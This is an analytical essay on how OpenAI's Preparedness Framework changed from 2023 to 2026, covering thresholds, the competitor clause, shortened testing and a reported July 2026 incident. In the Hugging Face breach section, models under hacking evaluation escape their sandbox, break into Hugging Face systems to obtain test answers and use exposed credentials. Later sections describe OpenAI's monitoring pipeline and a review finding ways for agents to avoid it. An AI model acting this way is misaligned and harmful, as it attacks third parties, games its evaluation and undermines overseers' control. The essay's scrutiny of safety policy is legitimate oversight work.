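OpenAI changed its rule for releasing risky models less than Goldman and Kahn (2025) suggested in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. They reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, having previously ruled out anything above medium. But the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could have released a very capable model under either version. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, also thought the rule worked much as before, though he doubted that the safeguards would be good enough.

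The vaguer test is a more serious problem. In 2023 OpenAI planned to rerun its evaluations with the safeguards in place and check the model's score. In 2025 it had a group of its own safety leaders judge whether the safeguards were sufficient, and its executives make the final decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review posted soon afterwards, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to models that might misbehave inside the company. But the reviewer wrote that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not specify how confident it had to be in its safeguards.

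OpenAI made its critical threshold for hacking easier to reach, because a model no longer has to be able to break into all software. It made the threshold for AI research harder to reach. One test for AI research is a fivefold speedup, and OpenAI's example is a jump like the one from o1 to o3 every four weeks for several months. Mowshowitz pointed out that about three such jumps would have happened before the company could confirm it had reached the threshold. The other test, a superhuman research agent, might give an earlier warning.

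### Persuasion and fine-tuning

In the 2023 version, a model was rated critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in 2025 because it now tracked only risks that met five criteria, including that the harm be immediate or impossible to undo. It would deal with persuasion through its usage rules, which restrict political campaigning, and by investigating misuse.

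One AI safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that this was reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than biological weapons. That defence is fair for ordinary propaganda, which people can notice and answer, but much weaker for the old critical level. Mowshowitz argued that a model that can convince almost anyone of almost anything may also convince people not to stop it.

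EU law has since led OpenAI to address part of this subject again. The EU's code of practice lists harmful manipulation among the risks companies must assess, and OpenAI covers it in the governance framework it published in May 2026.

OpenAI's change to its promise on fine-tuning got less attention. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen material, such as virology papers, and it can bring out abilities that don't show up with ordinary prompts. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. In 2025 it promised to test a version that almost never refuses. It also promised to match the tests to the access attackers would have, for example by fine-tuning a model if it planned to publish the weights.

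Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was happy overall that it had updated the framework. He had a point about "quietly", because OpenAI described this change in its list of updates as more detail about how it draws out a model's abilities. A model that doesn't refuse is a good stand-in for one that a user has jailbroken, but it may be less capable in virology than one that somebody has stolen and retrained.

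### The competitor clause

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out four conditions. The company must:

- rigorously confirm that the risk has actually changed;
- publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment;
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
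- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The last condition makes this clause stricter than Anthropic's and Google's, because OpenAI must stay at least slightly safer than its most careless rival. Critics still saw a race to the bottom, which Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said was speeding up. Gary Marcus said the clause showed that nothing OpenAI promised about safety was "carved in stone". Their worry is reasonable, because OpenAI could meet the condition with weak safeguards if a rival had almost none.

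OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. It would have to announce this, and it did not invoke the clause when it released its most dangerous model in 2026. However, the framework also lets rivals' models affect decisions in a second, less visible way. When OpenAI's safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. None of the four conditions applies to that step. If the group approved weaker safeguards because a similar model was already available, the public might never find out.

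R1 came before the clause and is exactly the kind of release the clause describes, so it could have influenced OpenAI. OpenAI wrote of a "growing number of labs producing frontier AI" but did not name DeepSeek. Anthropic and Google already had similar exceptions, and OpenAI acknowledged borrowing other parts of its framework from Anthropic and Meta, so it could easily have taken this idea from its American rivals too.

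### Shorter tests and a missing system card

Four days before the new framework came out, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. OpenAI had given testers six months for GPT-4, the newspaper wrote, but gave some less than a week for o3, a reasoning model due out that month. People familiar with the process blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

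Both accounts can be true. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up, with slower "deep dives" to check the automated results. Automated tests can run thousands of questions overnight, but they cannot replace an expert who needs three weeks to notice that a model behaves strangely. The framework sets no minimum testing time, so a week of testing does not breach it.

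R1 may have added to the pressure, but the habit was older, as the rushed tests of GPT-4o in May 2024 show.

In the same week as the new framework, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. It said none was needed because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. This was consistent with its promise to publish safety findings "with each frontier model release", but OpenAI decides which models count as frontier. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" to avoid reporting on powerful models. By the definitions used here, OpenAI bent the promise. GPT-4.1 may not have needed new tests for biological weapons, but OpenAI could easily have published a few pages explaining why.

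### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and the other was a stronger research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. To see the models' full ability, the company made them less likely to refuse and turned off the filters it uses on public models.

The models escaped through an unknown flaw in software meant to limit their internet access. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke into its production systems to get them. They also got into four accounts on other services using login details they found exposed online. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, according to Willison. OpenAI's security team had also noticed the activity, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models were its own.

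OpenAI first stopped running its strongest models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It let some of this work resume fairly soon under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) linked that pause to the breach, and OpenAI later did too.

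### Astra

OpenAI's next major model, Astra, played no part in the break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level for hacking. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. According to Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said the company had volunteered its plan to delay the release. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability.

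OpenAI gave the fullest account of the halt on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The two-week pause had ended by then, but the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, along with "a significant number" of other workloads. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra critical, the first time the company had given a model that rating. Astra had scored perfectly on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent ones. In that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. With experts guiding the assessment, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

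OpenAI judged the model safe enough to release anyway, with its safeguards on. Its most advanced hacking features would go at first only to a small group of testers, then to members of a programme for people who defend computer systems. By late October, OpenAI had released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's evidence for the safeguards was encouraging but incomplete. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving about one in 12 for the other filters to catch. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks from the test that had gone wrong in July, and planted tempting targets nearby. Sol went after the targets in 56% of runs and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, so the result is weaker evidence about failures it has not yet seen.

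### Which safeguards the framework required

OpenAI had foreseen something like the July breach. In the 2025 framework, it warned that a model good at hacking and able to work alone for long periods might bypass "sandboxing or monitoring", and so undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. But its detailed rules for the high level, where it had placed Sol, mostly covered other situations.

| Safeguard | Required by the 2025 framework? | When OpenAI applied it |
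|---|---|---|
| Filters against misuse | Yes, for public release at the high level | Before the breach, but switched off for the test |
| Security controls during development | Yes, at the high level | Before the breach, then strengthened |
| Protection against a model acting on its own | Yes, for large-scale internal use of models rated high for hacking | Partly before the breach |
| Stronger isolation of code that models write | Not specifically | After the breach |
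| Monitoring of all training and tests with tools, for models as capable as Sol or better | Not specifically | After the breach |
| Monitoring whenever Astra uses tools | Critical models need extra safeguards, but the framework does not name them | From 7 August |
| Limited access to advanced hacking features | One possible way to make release safe | At Astra's release |

OpenAI later found that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. But its framework tells testers to use a version of the model that almost never refuses, so the most dangerous version is the one being tested, and the rules for containing it during tests were weak. In February, during its dispute with The Midas Project, the company had defended a narrow reading of its rule on models that act on their own. Its models' behavior five months later showed that leaving the rule open to interpretation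 was risky.

The new monitoring begins with detectors that look at a model's internal activity each time it produces a piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these flag a likely breach of a critical boundary, OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and otherwise they are expected to stop the work. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches. (This figure is unrelated to the 20% pledge of 2023.)

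METR's review in October 2026 found gaps in the monitoring OpenAI had in place on 21 July, including several ways for an agent to avoid it. In November, OpenAI brought in METR and three other organisations to assess its safeguards from the inside, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise to stop

The 2025 framework has two different rules for a model that reaches the critical threshold. In the main text, OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. A stricter rule in the table of thresholds requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a critical standard.

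OpenAI probably satisfied the looser rule, since it tightened its security, extended its monitoring and held back the work that did not comply. It did not clearly satisfy the stricter rule. From 7 August it suspected that Astra was critical, but it paused only some of the work on the model. It restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra four days before it confirmed the rating. OpenAI says it had put new safety and security requirements in place by then, and these could count as the missing standard. But it has described them only in general terms, so outsiders cannot check whether the run met them.

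OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the critical level, but it had not done so when it gave Astra that rating. The word "expect" makes this more a forecast than a promise, but OpenAI had good reason to include it because the company had not yet written its rules for critical models.

By the definitions used here, OpenAI bent its promise to stop. It deserves more credit than "bent" suggests, because it halted valuable work while its rivals carried on, and it told the public about the halt.

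The first framework included a worked example close to what happened. In it, OpenAI forecasts that a new model will become critical for hacking within six months, stops training until safeguards are ready, and continues only after independent auditors confirm that they work. In 2026, the warning came after a few days of tests on a nearly finished model, and OpenAI confirmed the rating less than four weeks later. Better forecasting might have given OpenAI time to write a proper standard.

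### What caused the halt

The breach caused the two-week pause. OpenAI wrote in September that it had stopped the training "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to strengthen its infrastructure. The models involved were Sol, which OpenAI rated high, and a prototype that it has not publicly rated critical, so the framework did not clearly require a halt.

The framework had more influence on what happened to Astra. It defined the critical level, and on the day OpenAI could no longer rule that level out, the company added monitoring and paused more work. The framework and the breach probably both contributed to the hold on the largest run. OpenAI told Axios, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that its measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. That fits the evidence for Astra but not for the first two weeks.

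We can't tell how much OpenAI would have done for Astra without the breach. The framework would have required extra safeguards, but the company might have interpreted its vague wording more loosely if it had not just been embarrassed by its models. Government pressure could also explain the limited release, since officials had made OpenAI restrict access to GPT-5.6 in June.

OpenAI went ahead with the halt even though competition was fiercer than when R1 came out. The halt may have been easier for OpenAI to accept because it was short and because Anthropic had just found that its own models had also broken into real systems during tests. Even so, OpenAI halted without relying on an agreement, a law or its competitor clause. By October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* was calling for collective action by the labs and government intervention to control the pace of frontier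 AI development.

### The framework that has not appeared

In August OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The proposal is modelled on the "safety cases" that the aviation and nuclear industries use, which are structured arguments backed by evidence. OpenAI described its proposals as early guidelines and said it was still working on a framework to codify them.

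OpenAI does not seem to have published a new framework since. Its *Safety* page lists its publications from 7 October to 9 November, including new rules for how its models should behave and a system for stopping AI workloads, but no new framework. On 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk* explained how OpenAI contains, tests and monitors its models, but it did not formally replace the 2025 policy.

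It is also unclear who will write the new version. In 2023 OpenAI promised a dedicated Preparedness team to run the tests and maintain the framework. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team in July 2026, the month of the breach. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). In the meantime, the April 2025 framework still applies to Astra's successors. It requires OpenAI to halt development of a critical model until the company has specified a standard, which it has not yet published.
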